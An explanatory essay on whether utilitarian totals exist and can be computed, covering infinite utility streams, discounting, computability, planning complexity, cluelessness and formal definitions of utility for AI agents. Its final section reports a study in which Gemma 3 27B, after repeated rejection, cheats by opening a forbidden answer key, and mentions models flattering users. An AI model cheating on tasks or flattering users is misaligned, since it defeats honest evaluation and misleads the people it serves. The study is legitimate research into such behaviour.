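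If s is greater than r, then x(s) has all the ones in x(r) and infinitely many more. Moving one of these extra ones to the position of z(r)'s additional 1, if x(s) doesn't already have a 1 there, shows that x(s) is better than z(r). The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r. Each gap would have to contain a different fraction, but there are more values of r than there are fractions.

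### An ordering that nobody can describe

Szpilrajn's theorem relies on the axiom of choice, the assumption that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each. Often we can give a rule for picking, such as taking the left shoe from each of infinitely many pairs. With infinitely many pairs of identical socks, we have no such rule and need the axiom to guarantee that a selection exists. Svensson's proof likewise shows that there is a way to fill all the gaps consistently, without specifying what it is.

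Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that no such ordering could be explicitly described without the axiom of choice. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, and Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, confirmed versions of the conjecture in different ways. Both show that any such ordering could be used to construct a mathematical object whose existence cannot be proved from the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice.

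Lauwers uses streams of zeros and ones, which can be built from an endless list of dates, such as 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 12 and so on. If power passes between two parties, Red and Blue, at each date, then Red governs generations 1 and 2, Blue governs 3, Red governs 4 to 6, Blue governs 7 and 8, and so on. In the Red stream, generations under Red have 1 and all others have 0. In the Blue stream, only generations under Blue have 1. A complete ordering determines whether the Blue stream is better than the Red one for every such list, so it sorts the lists into those where it is better and those where it is not.

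Lauwers shows that crossing dates off the list can always change the answer:

- If the Blue stream is better, cross off the first date. Red now governs first, and it has exactly the terms that used to be Blue's. Blue has Red's old terms apart from the first. The better stream now belongs to Red.
- If the Red stream is better, crossing off the first date gives Blue all of Red's old terms but one. Crossing off a few more dates merges some of the other party's early terms into Blue's. By finite anonymity, the generations Blue gains can make up for those it lost, so Blue's stream becomes the better one.
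- If the two are equally good, cross off pairs of dates all along the list, so that Blue absorbs infinitely many of Red's terms. By Pareto, the Blue stream becomes better.

So no endless list gives the same answer for all the endless lists that one can make from it by deletion. Mathematicians call a collection with this property non-Ramsey, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice cannot prove that such a collection exists. They therefore cannot prove that the ordering exists. (Ramsey himself, in a paper on saving published in 1928, called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones.)

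Zame allows utilities to take any value from 0 to 1. He shows that the ordering would produce a set too irregular to have a well-defined size. He also makes precise the sense in which nobody can describe the ordering explicitly. Even with the axiom of choice, nobody can define a particular ordering and prove from the standard axioms that it meets the conditions.

Many different complete orderings satisfy Pareto and finite anonymity, and a utilitarian who believes that one of them is correct cannot say which. This is worse than not knowing how many grains of sand there are on Earth. Lauwers recalls that Hermann Weyl compared such existence proofs to news that a treasure exists but not where it is, and adds that in this case it is certain that no one will ever reveal the location.

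Zame wrongly claimed that any ordering of this kind must treat almost all pairs of streams as equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, construct a counterexample by slightly changing Svensson's argument. Given two randomly chosen streams, their complete ordering ranks one above the other with probability 1, but it too depends on the axiom of choice. In their correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, they explain why the mistake does not affect Zame's other theorems.

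### Asking for less efficiency

Strong Pareto may be too strict, since it requires the ordering to rank an outcome higher even if only one generation among infinitely many gains. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, and Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, give results for weaker versions. In each row of the table, finite anonymity holds and no generation loses.

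| A stream must count as better when the gainers are | Is there a utility function? |
|---|---|
| At least one generation | No |
| Infinitely many generations | No |
| At least a fixed share of generations in the long run | Only if there are finitely many levels of utility |
| All but finitely many generations | Only if the levels contain no copy of the integers |

A copy of the integers is a series of levels that goes on endlessly upwards and downwards. The levels 1, 2, 3, … contain no copy because every downward series stops, but the levels between 0 and 1 do contain one, such as …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. The condition holds exactly when the possible levels consist of a set that is well-ordered in the mathematician's sense, followed by one that is well-ordered in reverse. Either set may be empty.

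For the levels 1, 2, 3, …, Dubey and Laguzzi give an explicit rule. It prefers the stream with fewer generations at level 1. If the counts are equal and finite, it compares the numbers at level 2, and so on. If it reaches a level where both streams have infinitely many generations, it ranks them as equally good. The rule is complete and has a utility function, but it is hardly utilitarian. It treats (1, 100, 1, 100, …) as no better than (1, 2, 1, 2, …), although half of all generations are far better off in the first. If wellbeing varies continuously, even this weak form of Pareto makes every complete ordering non-constructive.

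Replacing anonymity with a concern for the worse off does not avoid the problem either. In *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Lauwers (2014) reports a proof that a complete ordering is also non-constructive if it satisfies both strong Pareto and Hammond equity. Hammond equity favours narrowing the gap between a better-off generation and a worse-off one. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) continues this line of research.

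### Discounting the future

Economists most often give up equal treatment. They multiply the utility of each generation by a factor α, slightly less than 1, for every period that passes before it lives:

x₁ + αx₂ + α²x₃ + …

If utilities stay within fixed limits, the discounted sum is always finite and ranks every pair of streams. Tjalling Koopmans proved that five postulates, including continuity, lead to such a sum. He preferred, on ethical grounds, to treat generations alike, but he described discounting as "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin".

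The choice of α makes a large difference. According to figures that Lauwers reproduces, at a discount rate of 1.4%, a dollar invested now has to be worth about $16 in 200 periods to be better than spending it today. At 2.7%, it has to be worth about $206.

A lower discount rate does not remove the difficulty. Lauwers imagines a society that lives off a forest. If it cuts only what grows back, every generation has a utility of 0.25 forever. Alternatively, the first n generations can cut less and have a utility of 0.1, the next n can cut as much as they like and have 1, and every later generation has 0. At a discount rate of 1.4% per generation, the best plan of the second kind sets n to about 57. Its discounted value is the same as if every generation had 0.30, which is more than preserving the forest gives. At a lower rate the destruction comes later, but the best plan that destroys the forest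 still has a higher discounted sum than preserving it.

Kenneth Arrow defended discounting later generations' wellbeing on the grounds that equal weights could require the present generation to give up nearly everything it has for an investment that would benefit every later generation forever. This is a serious objection to how much utilitarianism demands, but it does not show that later people's wellbeing is worth less.

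A utilitarian can also discount for the chance that a generation will never exist. This does not favour anyone because of when they live, and if the risk of extinction is constant, the expected sum is finite. But someone who assigns any probability to an endless future still has to rank endless streams.

### Overtaking and its gaps

Another approach keeps equal weights and compares running totals. On the overtaking criterion, x is better than y if its total eventually gets ahead by some fixed amount and stays at least that far ahead. Some streams never settle, however:

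| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stream | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second stream | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Difference in running totals | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The first stream is ahead at every odd date and the second at every even date, so neither overtakes the other. One could complete the criterion by counting only the odd dates, or only the even ones. But one would then have to make a similar decision for every way of dividing the dates into two groups, and keep all the decisions consistent. A free ultrafilter provides such a set of decisions, and its existence again depends on a form of the axiom of choice. Even if the criterion is left incomplete, no real-valued function preserves its rankings, as Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*.

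The verdicts can also depend on the order in which we count. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, compare (3/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). The first stream's running total is always higher, by at least half a unit. They then rearrange both streams in the same way and get (0, 0, 3/2, 0, 1, …) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). Now the second stream's running total is always higher, although nobody's utility has changed. This dependence on order may be acceptable if generations come in a fixed sequence, but not if the numbers belong to people scattered through an infinite universe.

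Long-run averages fill some of the gaps. Both streams in the table have an average that tends to 1, so they rank as equal. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) studies this approach. But a long-run average ignores anything that affects only finitely many generations. A future in which the next billion generations suffer and everyone after them flourishes has the same average as one in which everyone flourishes.

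### How much equal treatment to require

If anonymity causes the trouble, one could weaken it. Asheim and colleagues discuss *relative* anonymity, which says that the ranking of two streams should not change when we rearrange both in the same way. This is weaker than ordinary anonymity for partial orderings, but not for complete orderings when the rearrangements are finite. Suppose a stream x ranked above y, the stream we get by exchanging two generations in x. Making the same exchange in both streams turns x into y and y into x, so y would also have to rank above x. This is a contradiction, so a complete ordering must rank the two as equally good.

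If the same rearrangement of both streams may move infinitely many generations, no complete ordering can meet the condition and strong Pareto, with or without the axiom of choice. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) states this result, and a small example shows why it holds:

- P = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- Q = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)
- R = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

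One rearrangement swaps P and Q, so neither can be better than the other. Another keeps the second place fixed and swaps P and R, so the same is true of them. If all outcomes were comparable, P would be as good as Q and as good as R, and Q and R would be equally good by transitivity. But Q gives one more person a utility of 1 and lowers no one's utility, so it is better than R by Pareto. A utilitarian who keeps Pareto must therefore accept that some outcomes are incomparable when people have no natural order.

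Partial orderings can still do useful work. Basu and Mitra proposed in 2007 that x is at least as good as y if, from some date on, no generation is worse off in x, and the total up to that date is at least as great. Lauwers applies this rule to three streams in which everyone eventually reaches 0.5:

| Stream | Before reaching 0.5 | Total for the first 3,001 generations |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3,001 generations at 0.3 | 900.3 |
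| y | 2,000 generations at 0.2 | 900.5 |
| z | 1,000 generations at 0.1, then 1,000 at 0.3 | 900.5 |

The rule ranks y and z equally and puts both above x. It doesn't need the axiom of choice or depend on the order of counting. But it cannot compare (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …), which adds up to 2, with (−1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, …), which adds up to 1, because every generation after the first is better off in the second stream. The criterion of Asheim and colleagues ranks the first stream higher, also without depending on the order of counting, but it does not rank pairs like P and Q.

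These rules work best when the effects of a choice end or fade, which is their main limitation for a utilitarian. A decision about climate policy changes who meets whom and which children are born, so it could alter the wellbeing of every later generation by amounts that never shrink. If the difference between the options' running totals keeps swinging back and forth, the sum doesn't rank them.

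## Whether the sum can be computed

Suppose a population is finite and its members' wellbeing has a common unit and a true zero, so that the total exists. There may still be no algorithm for computing it, the algorithm may take too long, or nobody may have the facts it needs. Chess players see the whole board and could in principle find perfect play by searching every possible game, but the search would take far too long. A computer could add up the coins in every pocket in London in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows what is in the pockets.

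### Numbers that a program can produce

A real number is computable if a program that always stops can give it to within any margin of error. Both π and √2 are computable, although their decimals never end. Finite sums of computable numbers are computable too. To find Ann and Ben's total wellbeing to within 0.01, a program finds each person's wellbeing to within 0.005 and adds the results. The same method works for eight billion people, with smaller margins.

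An endless series of generations can have a finite total wellbeing that no algorithm can compute. Ernst Specker showed in 1949 how to build such cases. Suppose we number all possible computer programs and run them side by side, giving each a little more time in turn. The first generation's wellbeing depends on which program stops first, the second's on which stops second, and so on. A generation matched with program 7 has a wellbeing of 1/2⁷, or 1/128. Anyone can compute a given generation's wellbeing by waiting for its program to stop, and the total cannot exceed 1. But someone who could compute the total would know when less than 1/128 remained to be added, and if program 7 had not stopped by then, it never would. The same test would show whether any other program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, for every program.

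The halting problem also makes it impossible to compare totals reliably. For any program, let x be 0 if it never stops and 1/2ˢ if it stops after s steps. x is computable, because it can be found to within 1/2ᵏ by running the program for k steps and reporting 0 if it is still going. An algorithm that could always determine whether x equals 0 would solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can always decide whether two computable numbers are equal.

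Calculating two totals more and more precisely will eventually show which is greater if they differ, but if they are equal, the calculation never ends, because a tiny difference can never be ruled out. A utilitarian can still choose an option at most one unit below the best by computing each option's total to within half a unit and picking the highest result. This doesn't require finding out whether any two totals are equal.

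### From preferences to computable utilities

If wellbeing consists of satisfied preferences, it helps to know whether a program can turn preferences into numbers. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, study consumers who can handle only computable quantities and prices. They call a preference computable if a program, given any two bundles of goods, answers "yes" exactly when the consumer prefers the first. The program may run forever when the answer is no. They prove that a preference is computable if and only if it has a computable utility function.

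The usual construction of a utility function requires knowing when the consumer is indifferent between two bundles, which a program generally cannot determine. Richter and Wong instead use only strict preferences. They list enough bundles to separate any two that the consumer ranks differently, and match them to the fractions between 0 and 1 in order of preference. Every other bundle gets the greatest lower bound of the numbers assigned to the listed bundles that the consumer prefers to it.

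Computable preferences must also be continuous, meaning that a small enough change to either bundle never reverses a strict preference. This excludes Mill's ranking of pleasures if higher pleasure varies continuously. On that ranking, 3 units of higher pleasure and 5 of lower are better than 3 of higher and none of lower. A program that judged the first bundle better would have read only finitely many decimal places of each 3, so it would give the same answer if the second 3 were very slightly larger. That answer would be wrong, because the second bundle would then contain more higher pleasure. Leximin fails for the same reason.

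Even when a utility function is computable, there may be no computable choice that maximizes it. Richter and Wong cite known examples in which no program can specify a best affordable bundle of goods. They prove that some program can if mixing two bundles never produces one worse than both.

Their result concerns only the order of preferences, but Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* uses gambles to obtain utilities on an interval scale. The main condition is that, for any simple gamble, one program can list everything the person ranks above it and another can list everything the person ranks below it. If the preferences also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, they have a computable utility function, which can be calculated from the preferences themselves.

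Ann's dinner had a utility of 0.6 because she was indifferent between dinner and a 60% chance of the concert. The classical proof shows only that some such probability exists, and a program cannot confirm indifference, so a new proof was needed. A program can list probabilities at which she prefers dinner and others at which she prefers the gamble. The first list approaches 0.6 from below and the second from above, so together they determine the number to any desired precision. Lopez-Wild proves the converse only when the set of outcomes is compact in a computable sense, a condition that the numbers from 0 to 1 meet but the whole number line does not.

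Neither theorem gives a value for k, the number of Ann's units that count as much as one of Ben's. If the council had a computable value for k, a program could compute the weighted sum.

### Goals that no program can evaluate

Requiring utility to be computable rules out some goals that people can easily state. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) criticises a view he calls reductive utility, in which a world is a complete physical description of the universe, utility assigns a number to each world, and a program can compute that number.

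Demski's counterexample is a button that you can push on any day. Pushing it is worth 10 whenever you do it, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day you push and a 0 on every other day. A program that prints −10 after reading a million zeros will be wrong if the next digit is a 1. If it keeps reading until it finds a 1, it will never give an answer for the world that is all zeros. So no program can compute this utility. Someone who wants humanity to get rid of malaria eventually, and doesn't mind when, has a goal of the same form.

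Some rankings of endless futures have this problem too. A long-run average ignores any finite number of generations, so no program can estimate it by reading finitely many of them. A discounted sum is computable if wellbeing stays within known limits. If every generation's wellbeing is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, for example, the first 66 generations determine the sum to within 0.01. No program computes the complete orderings of endless streams that nobody can describe, or Caspar Oesterheld's formal definition of preference utilitarianism.

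Demski concludes that rational agents don't need utilities for whole worlds. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, an agent gives values directly to events, such as pushing the button this week. An event's value has to be the average of the values of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2 and so on. Her expected utility starts at 0 and falls to −3.3 after one day without a push, −6 after two days and −7.8 after three. These sums are easy to compute, and they give Ann a good reason to push the button today.

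Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment on Demski's post, doubts that expectations are usually easy to compute. Suppose a machine picks a program at random on the first day and pushes the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. Anyone can simulate any given day, but the probability that the machine ever pushes the button is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Kosoy also finds discontinuous goals poorly motivated, because they may leave an agent with no best plan. For example, if pushing the button became slightly more valuable each day, it would always be better to wait one more day, but never pushing it would be the worst outcome.

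Demski replies that he wants a theory to cover every coherent set of preferences, so that it doesn't exclude any that humans have. Where no plan is best, he would accept a limit on the agent's losses. Kosoy's example shows that valuing events doesn't always solve the problem, but not that it is confused to want the button pushed eventually. A utilitarian who cares about all future generations can hardly avoid goals of this kind.

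### Too many plans

Even when an algorithm exists, it may take too long to run. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. To separate this problem of running time from the difficulty of prediction, suppose a council can look up the total wellbeing that any act or plan would produce.

An agent that can choose only one act from a list of n looks up the n totals and picks the highest. If the totals haven't been computed, adding up the effects of 100 acts on eight billion people takes 800 billion additions, which a computer doing a billion a second would finish in about 13 minutes.

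But the council can usually do several things. A bus route and a new park may be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, so it has to consider combinations. With n possible acts, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, not counting doing nothing. The order may also matter, since it is better to lay pipes before resurfacing a road. When order matters, four acts give 64 possible plans, of which 4 have one step, 12 have two, 24 have three and 24 have all four.

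| Possible acts | Totals to look up for single acts | For combinations | For ordered plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7.2 × 10³² |

A computer that calculates a billion totals a second would take about a millisecond to total every combination of 20 acts, but about 210 years to total every combination in every order.

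If any plan could have any value, the council would have to evaluate every plan, because the one it skipped might be the best. Real plans have more structure. If the acts didn't affect one another, the council could judge each act separately and do every one that was worth doing.

A weaker assumption is that adding a project never lowers the total, and that each project adds less the more the council has already done. If the council can afford 10 projects out of 30, there are about 30 million ways to choose them. Picking one project at a time, always the one that adds most, takes only 255 evaluations. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that this method always achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible gain, but for a utilitarian a shortfall of up to 37% could still mean many lives.

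### Predicting what a plan will do

In reality the council also has to predict the results of each plan. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram with probabilities attached and arrows from causes to their direct effects. For example, one arrow might run from rain to flooding and another from flooding to homelessness. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard.

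Planning a series of acts seems to be harder still. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied decision makers who see only part of their situation, like a doctor choosing between tests and treatments without knowing the disease. They showed that finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that if the number of steps has no limit, no algorithm can find the best plan in every such case, even with unlimited time.

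These results are about how quickly the worst cases get harder as problems grow, so they don't show that a typical case is hard. If the causes in a network form a single chain, exact probabilities are quick to compute even when the chain is long. Dagum and Luby later found a fast way to approximate probabilities in networks with no probabilities close to zero. But a utilitarian can't choose which network describes the world, and some of the most important outcomes, such as wars and pandemics, may have probabilities close to zero in any given year.

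Sometimes even a good approximation can't be computed quickly. A nurse may have many patients and time to visit only a few each day, while the conditions of the others keep changing. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that for a general problem of this form, known as the restless bandit, even telling whether the best schedule achieves any benefit is intractable. So no fast method can always find a schedule that is, say, at least half as good as the best one.

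Other moral theories may be no easier to apply. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) found that consequentialism and deontologism, which judges acts by rules and duties, were in equivalent complexity classes, and that hedonism was less complex than either.

### What nobody could know

Even with unlimited computing time, calculating the sum would require knowing what each act would lead to. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that consequentialists are almost entirely ignorant of this. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, his argument is that acts that affect which people will exist plausibly have massive effects that nobody can trace, and so do the acts that lead up to them. These include many of our most important acts and a great many trivial ones, so the consequences we can foresee are a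 tiny part of the whole.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people's journeys by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does, and every later consequence of it, is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

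The example suggests that the effects of an act spread, although the philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought they die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves shows that the good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose helping the old lady benefits her by 1 unit and has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each also worth 1 unit and equally likely to be good or bad. On average, these effects leave a surplus of about 80 units in one direction or the other, so helping her has only a 50.4% chance of being better overall than walking past. The typical surplus grows with the square root of the number of effects.

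But the *expected* value of helping is still 1 unit higher. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Greaves argues that we should give the two stories the same probability, so they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value. We need only this difference to compare two acts, not the expected value of the whole future under each.

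Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle leads to contradictions if we apply it without restriction. For example, if we know only that a book's cover has a single colour, the probability that it is red seems to be 1/2 when the alternatives are red and not red, but much lower when we list all the colours separately. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since doctors rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials. She argues that this version should cover cases like the paired stories about the old lady. Her reply seems right, although nobody has yet stated the restriction precisely.

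Greaves thinks another kind of case is much more serious. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out insecticide-treated bednets, and charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets save young children's lives at a low cost. Saving a child also affects the future size of the population, both through the child's descendants and because parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. There are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and it is unclear how to weigh them. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply.

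Suppose, for illustration, that saving a child is worth 60 units to the child, and that the effects on population are worth either +200 or −200. If p is the probability that they are good, the expected value is

60 + 200p − 200(1 − p) = 400p − 140,

which is positive only if p is above 0.35. Someone whose evidence supports any value of p from 0.2 to 0.8 can say only that the expected value is between −60 and +180.

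Greaves suggests representing such a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one. Giving and not giving then cannot be ranked, much as the council could not rank X and Y without knowing k. Both options are permissible if an act is ruled out only when some alternative is better on every function, but neither is permissible if an act is ruled out whenever some alternative is better on at least one. Greaves allows that a sceptic may be right that people should just settle on a probability and maximise. But two equally reasonable donors could then settle on 0.3 and 0.5, and the sum would favour giving for one and not giving for the other.

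*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case fails, and that the problem is therefore worse than she believes. Dorsey is less worried. In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012), he compares cluelessness to scepticism about the external world, which most philosophers don't regard as a reason to deny that the world exists. The comparison is a good defence of consequentialism's truth, but it doesn't help the donor. As Greaves points out, the donor's problem also affects any moral theory that gives consequences serious weight.

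### A standard of rightness instead of a procedure

Many utilitarians reply that nobody was ever supposed to do the calculation. In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales argued that utilitarianism could be an account of what makes acts right without being a procedure for deciding what to do. Peter Railton developed the idea in 1984. He described a sophisticated consequentialist, who is committed to the best outcome but doesn't always aim at it, because aiming at it can make things worse. For example, a husband who calculated the benefits of every kindness to his wife would probably be a worse husband without making the world any better.

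Decision theorists make a similar point about individual choice. Lopez-Wild quotes James Joyce: "No sensible person should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure".

The distinction is a good answer to the objection that no algorithm exists. The standard requires only that there be a fact about which act is best, and such facts don't depend on whether a program can find them. For example, you either eventually push Demski's button or you don't, whether or not a program can determine which. The distinction doesn't help when there is no fact about which act is best, as when an infinite sum changes with the order of addition.

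It also deals fairly well with the lack of time. One of the 7.2 × 10³² ways to order up to 30 acts may be the best even though nobody will ever look at most of them. People still need a procedure for deciding what to do, and finding the best one could be as hard as finding the best plan. If each of 30 rules can be adopted or rejected, there are over a billion possible codes. But utilitarians can improve the code they have without finding the best one. Mill observed that sailors go to sea with the nautical almanac already calculated, and he thought that people had likewise had the whole past of the human species to learn what effects actions tend to have.

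The reply is weakest against our ignorance of long-term effects. Sailors can check the almanac by seeing where they end up, but nobody can check a moral rule against its effects over the next thousand years. Expected value resolves the case of the old lady, since a habit of helping people has foreseeable benefits and there is no reason to expect its other effects to be bad rather than good. It doesn't resolve the case of the bednets. A general policy of funding them affects the population in the same way as a single donation, but on a larger scale, so anyone who cannot tell whether the donation raises the total has the same problem with the policy.

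There may not even be a fact about which act would have the best consequences. Greaves assumes determinism, so that each act would lead to exactly one future. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) argues that the usual claim that the right act is the one with the best consequences makes no sense on one reading, and on another presupposes something startling about what would have happened if we had acted differently. If the world is partly a matter of chance, there may be no truth about which child would have been born had you walked past the old lady. A utilitarian could then compare the chances of different futures, but would have to say which chances count, which is the problem the donor already faced.

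## Formal definitions of utility offered as goals for agents

A person can accept utilitarianism without defining utility exactly, but anyone building a machine to maximise utility has to give it a formula, or at least a signal of how well it is doing. Caspar Oesterheld made the fullest attempt to write such a formula for preference utilitarianism, the version that adds up satisfied preferences. Most practical work in artificial intelligence (AI) uses a much simpler number, called a reward, that the machine learns to accumulate.

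### Finding preferences in physical structures

Harsanyi's theorem starts with a list of people and a utility function for each. The physical world contains no such list, only arrangements of matter, some of which are animals. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, therefore tries to define which arrangements have preferences and what those preferences are.

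He works with cellular automata, toy universes made of cells. Each cell has one of finitely many states, and a fixed rule turns the present state of the whole universe into the next one. A *structure* is any pattern in a finite set of cells at one time, whether it is a brain, half a brain or a patch of empty space. A *history* is the complete sequence of the universe's states.

Oesterheld treats each possible utility function u as a hypothesis about what a structure is for. He imagines that someone chose the structure in order to maximise u, and asks how probable that is, given the structure. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, gives the answer:

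P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure).

P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before considering the structure. Oesterheld suggests assigning higher values to goals that a short computer program can describe. P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent with goal u would have chosen this structure. It is high when the structure serves u well and few other structures would. The increase in disorder around a rock doesn't show that the rock has disorder as a goal, because almost any other structure would have served that goal equally well.

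Suppose a cat and a snail share a shed that could stay dry or become damp. To keep things simple, consider only two hypotheses about each animal. The cat either wants the shed dry or doesn't care, and the snail either wants it damp or doesn't care. Give each of the two wants a probability of 0.2 at first. If an agent who wanted a dry shed would be 16 times as likely as an indifferent one to choose the cat's structure, the probability that the cat wants it dry rises to

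(16 × 0.2) / (16 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8.

If the ratio for the snail is 4, the probability that it wants the shed damp rises to 0.5.

To find a structure's welfare, we multiply the value each utility function gives the history by that function's probability, then add up the results. Total utility is the sum of this welfare over all structures at all times. Suppose the cat's function gives the dry history 1 and the damp one 0, the snail's does the reverse, and indifference gives both 0. If we count each animal once, the dry history scores 0.8 and the damp one 0.5, so the shed should stay dry. But a function with twice the values fits the snail's preferences equally well, and with that function the damp history scores 1, more than the dry one. Oesterheld acknowledges that the unit is arbitrary but sets the problem aside, hoping that using the same procedure for every structure is fair enough.

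The weights are questionable too. Oesterheld treats the probability of a goal as the degree to which the goal matters to the structure, not as an observer's uncertainty about what the cat really wants, because on this view there is no further fact for the observer to discover. The probability depends on how well the structure serves the goal, so a paralysed person who desperately wants to reach a glass of water could count for less than a healthy person with the same desire, which seems wrong.

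Oesterheld also acknowledges that no program can compute the total, because it covers every possible utility function and relies on an incomputable measure of simplicity. The sum may diverge or depend on the order of addition. In such cases, he would compare two histories by subtracting one's terms from the other's before adding, and treat them as incomparable or roughly equal if that doesn't settle the comparison. Applying the formula to the real world would require information about every particle and an agreed theory of rational choice.

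He also worries that trivial systems with trivial preferences might dominate the sum. He expects meaningless structures to get high probabilities only for constant utility functions, which make no difference to any choice. But if there were 10²⁰ simple patterns for every animal, each with a one-in-a-million probability of having some goal, together they would outweigh the animal by about 10¹⁴ to 1. Nobody can compute the formula, so it is hard to check whether anything like this happens.

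### Welfare defined by its role

Oesterheld identifies a structure's preferences by what it is good at bringing about, much as functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It defines a model's functional welfare as the welfare-like behaviour and tendencies that change when the model's own estimate of its progress towards its goals changes. "Welfare-like" means similar enough to what indicates good or bad welfare in beings that matter morally. For example, a model might cheat after repeated failure, as a desperate person might. The definition leaves open whether the model feels anything.

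Sceptics have objected that developers shape both the model and the signs of its welfare, so they can produce or remove the evidence at will. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare exists only to the extent that it helps to explain behaviour, and they propose three tests of whether it does:

1. Different indicators, such as tone, self-reports, internal activity and behaviour, should move together.
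2. The state should predict behaviour in settings unlike the one that produced it.
3. If training has changed the state, the trained model should still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation. Otherwise the training may have changed only how the model writes.

They tried the tests on Google's Gemma 3 27B model by repeatedly rejecting its answers. Another AI model then rated the frustration in Gemma's final reply from 0 to 10, and did the same for matched control conversations.

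| Setting | After rejection | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles (7 rejections) | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary requests (4 rejections) | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| A critic who keeps moving the goalposts (7 rejections) | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gemma only partly passed the first test. All indicators moved towards distress, but rated frustration rose most on ordinary requests, while the model's reports of negative feelings rose most with the critic. Those reports stayed high even after a neutral question brought rated frustration back almost to zero.

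The second test also gave a mixed result. After seven rejections the model misbehaved in 65% of cases, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies, mainly because it opened a forbidden answer key more often. Internal measures of the model's frustration and desperation predicted this misbehaviour. But rejection did not make the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors, and strengthening the desperation signal did not make it misbehave more.

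Some trained versions of the model passed the third test. One, trained on its own correct solutions narrated in a neutral tone, misbehaved 16 percentage points less often than the original when both continued the same conversations. But most of the improvement also appeared after neutral conversations, so the training had not specifically protected the model against rejection. Jhaveri and colleagues call their results, which all come from one model, preliminary.

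Jhaveri and colleagues don't combine the indicators into one score, and they think they have found a family of related states. If two indicators rank a pair of conversations differently, the definition alone doesn't determine which conversation is better for the model, which matters most for anyone hoping to find a quantity. Jhaveri and colleagues also don't recommend maximising functional welfare. They would keep it within a safe range, since a model in a very high state might flatter its users and one in a very low state might cheat.

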